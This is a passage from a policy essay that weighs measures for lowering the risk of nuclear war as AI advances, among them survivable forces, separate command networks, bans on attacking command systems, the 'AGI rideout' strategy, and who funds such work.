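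This policy is harder for Russia and China, which depend more on land-based missiles, and hardest for North Korea. The policy would also become harder for the United States if AI made submarines easy to find. Some proposals go further by separating warheads from missiles. That protects better against a hasty launch, but in a crisis both sides might rush to put the warheads back, and whichever finished first could be tempted to attack. Changing the plan while leaving the weapons ready avoids that race, though a rival can't see the change.

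### Forces that can survive

A state that expects its weapons to survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. It can help them survive by keeping more submarines at sea, moving mobile launchers more often or building decoys, none of which requires anyone else's agreement. Such measures have a good record. Britain, for example, has relied for decades on keeping a single submarine hidden at all times.

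Some of these steps take weeks, while a new class of submarine takes more than a decade. The slow projects are risky if AI progress is rapid, because the threat may change before they are finished. A government would do better to start with decoys, extra patrols and backup communications, and to build submarines mainly in case progress is slower. States already replacing old submarines have little choice, since the existing boats wear out.

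Adding launchers can provoke a rival into building more, so a state would usually do better to hide the weapons it already has. It should also make changes in calm times, when they look less like preparation for war.

### Separating nuclear from conventional networks

If nuclear and conventional forces used separate satellites and networks, an attack in a conventional war would be less likely to look like the start of a nuclear one. Jiang (2026) adds AI to the debate about the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, which has so far mostly concerned space and cyberspace. AI could connect the two even if they used separate satellites. For instance, armed forces might train one model on data from both and then use it for both.

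Governments have made little progress in separating their networks, and the United States is moving in the opposite direction by connecting more of its sensors and commanders. A state could separate its own networks without an agreement, but replacing satellites and communications would probably take ten years or more. The state would also lose some of the backup that shared systems provide.

As Schneider argued, separation could also make a deliberate attack more tempting. The best argument for separation is that a fight over conventional targets is more likely than a planned nuclear first strike. This is plausible for the United States and China, but less convincing for a small state whose few command centres a rival could destroy at once. Refusing to put the same AI model in both networks would be a cheaper and quicker way to stop entanglement from spreading.

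### Agreements not to attack command systems

Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on another country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit rules that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also suggests protecting energy, finance and healthcare, and agreeing on what "meaningful human control" means, so that the two governments don't use the term for different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

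Sisson's rule still allows a person to order an attack on nuclear command. A broader agreement would forbid such attacks. India and Pakistan signed a related agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these installations every January. The agreement has lasted through several conflicts, but a list of command networks would be much more sensitive than a list of power stations and laboratories.

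The broader ban would also be much harder to check. A state could keep spying on its rival's networks and claim it had no plans to damage them. Some military planners would object to the ban even if everyone obeyed it, because interfering with an enemy's launch orders might save cities in a nuclear war. They would give up less under Sisson's rule, which only bars them from letting a machine start the attack.

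The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises. The Council on Foreign Relations describes almost the reverse suspicion in China, where leading military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

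The risk of cheating is a good reason not to trade important capabilities for promises that nobody can check. It is a much weaker objection to Sisson's rule, because commanders have their own reasons to stop software from attacking another country's nuclear network without their approval. Governments could adopt the rule separately and tell each other later. An agreement would take longer. CNAS (2026) describes a year of "grinding diplomacy" before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a single pledge about human control of nuclear weapons.

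### Riding out the AI race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea of surviving an attack to AI. They worry that states will race dangerously to build artificial general intelligence because each believes that whoever builds it first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

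Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, helps explain why resilience might matter. It first models the AI race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from cooperation, which produces the most economic growth, but each one's best choice is to sabotage the other.

Better protection could change that choice. Suppose successful sabotage is worth 10 to the attacker, and the risk of retaliation carries an expected harm of 2 whether or not the sabotage works. With an even chance of success, the expected value of sabotage is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If backup data centres reduce the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected value falls to 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the attacker should not attack.

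This conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. If a rival believes that losing the race means losing its independence, making sabotage impossible could push it towards war. Rideout therefore works best if the rival trusts its own nuclear forces to survive, because it can then accept coming second. Making American AI more resilient might be less stabilising if the United States also threatened China's submarines.

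### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Slow AI progress | Rapid progress shared by several states | One state pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and military channels | High value, with time to build trust | High value, because there are more AI incidents to explain | Medium value, because weaker states may not believe the leader |
| Launch notifications | Medium value at very low cost | Medium value, and software can check them | Medium value, especially for nervous weaker states |
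| Fail-safe reviews | High value | Very high value if governments repeat them often | High value, but weaker states may resist delays |
| Ending reliance on launch on warning | Very high value | Very high value while enough weapons can survive | High value for the leader, risky for weaker states |
| Survivable forces | High value, including new submarines | High value for quick steps, less for slow ones | Very high value for weaker states, but may not be enough |
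| Separating networks | Medium to high value | Low value if unfinished, though separate AI models help | Medium value if the leader does it |
| Not attacking command systems | Medium value | High value for rules against attacks started by machines | Low value unless the leader accepts limits |

Fail-safe reviews seem the safest choice because they work quickly, need no agreement and reduce accidents in all three cases. Launch notifications probably prevent fewer wars, but they are so cheap that governments should adopt them anyway. For the United States, ending its reliance on launch on warning might do more good than either, as long as its submarines and command can survive an attack. Hotlines rank below these because they work only if someone answers.

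Survivable forces become more important if one state pulls ahead in AI, because the leader might be able to disarm its rivals, as Pimpale warns. If its lead became decisive, none of these measures would restore the balance. But governments would probably fear such a lead before any state had it, and a frightened government might be more likely to launch by mistake. Hotlines and reviews could still prevent a war in those years.

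Separating whole networks is the least robust choice because it is expensive and slow, and could make a planned attack easier. Large treaties also take a long time, but a government that expects slow AI progress should still pursue both.

### Who will pay for it?

Governments have to buy submarines and install hotlines, but private donors pay for much of the independent research and many of the unofficial meetings where ideas start. That funding has become less secure. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Newer donors have not clearly replaced it, and those who expect powerful AI to arrive soon have reason to fund AI work instead.

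A commenter on *Nearterm extinction risk from AI is wildly closer to total AI x-risk* estimates that donors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, influence $15.3 million in nuclear-risk spending. That is less than a quarter of the price of one American ground-based interceptor. The commenter says much of the spending seems aimed at limiting the immediate damage from a nuclear war, especially nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Preparing for nuclear winter could save many lives but does little to prevent the war.

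The right projects also depend on the donor's goal. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* discusses using the field as a "training ground" for governing other dangerous technologies. A donor with that aim might do just as well by funding cybersecurity. A donor who wants to prevent nuclear war in the next few years should look for work that governments can use soon, such as methods for testing AI in warning systems or rules for who answers a hotline.

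Small grants can be enough to fund this work. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since 2019, which led to the proposals by Sisson and Jiang. The US and Chinese governments agreed on an AI incident channel soon after those proposals appeared. Nobody has shown that the proposals caused the agreement, but officials were looking for a worked-out idea, and the proposals gave them one.
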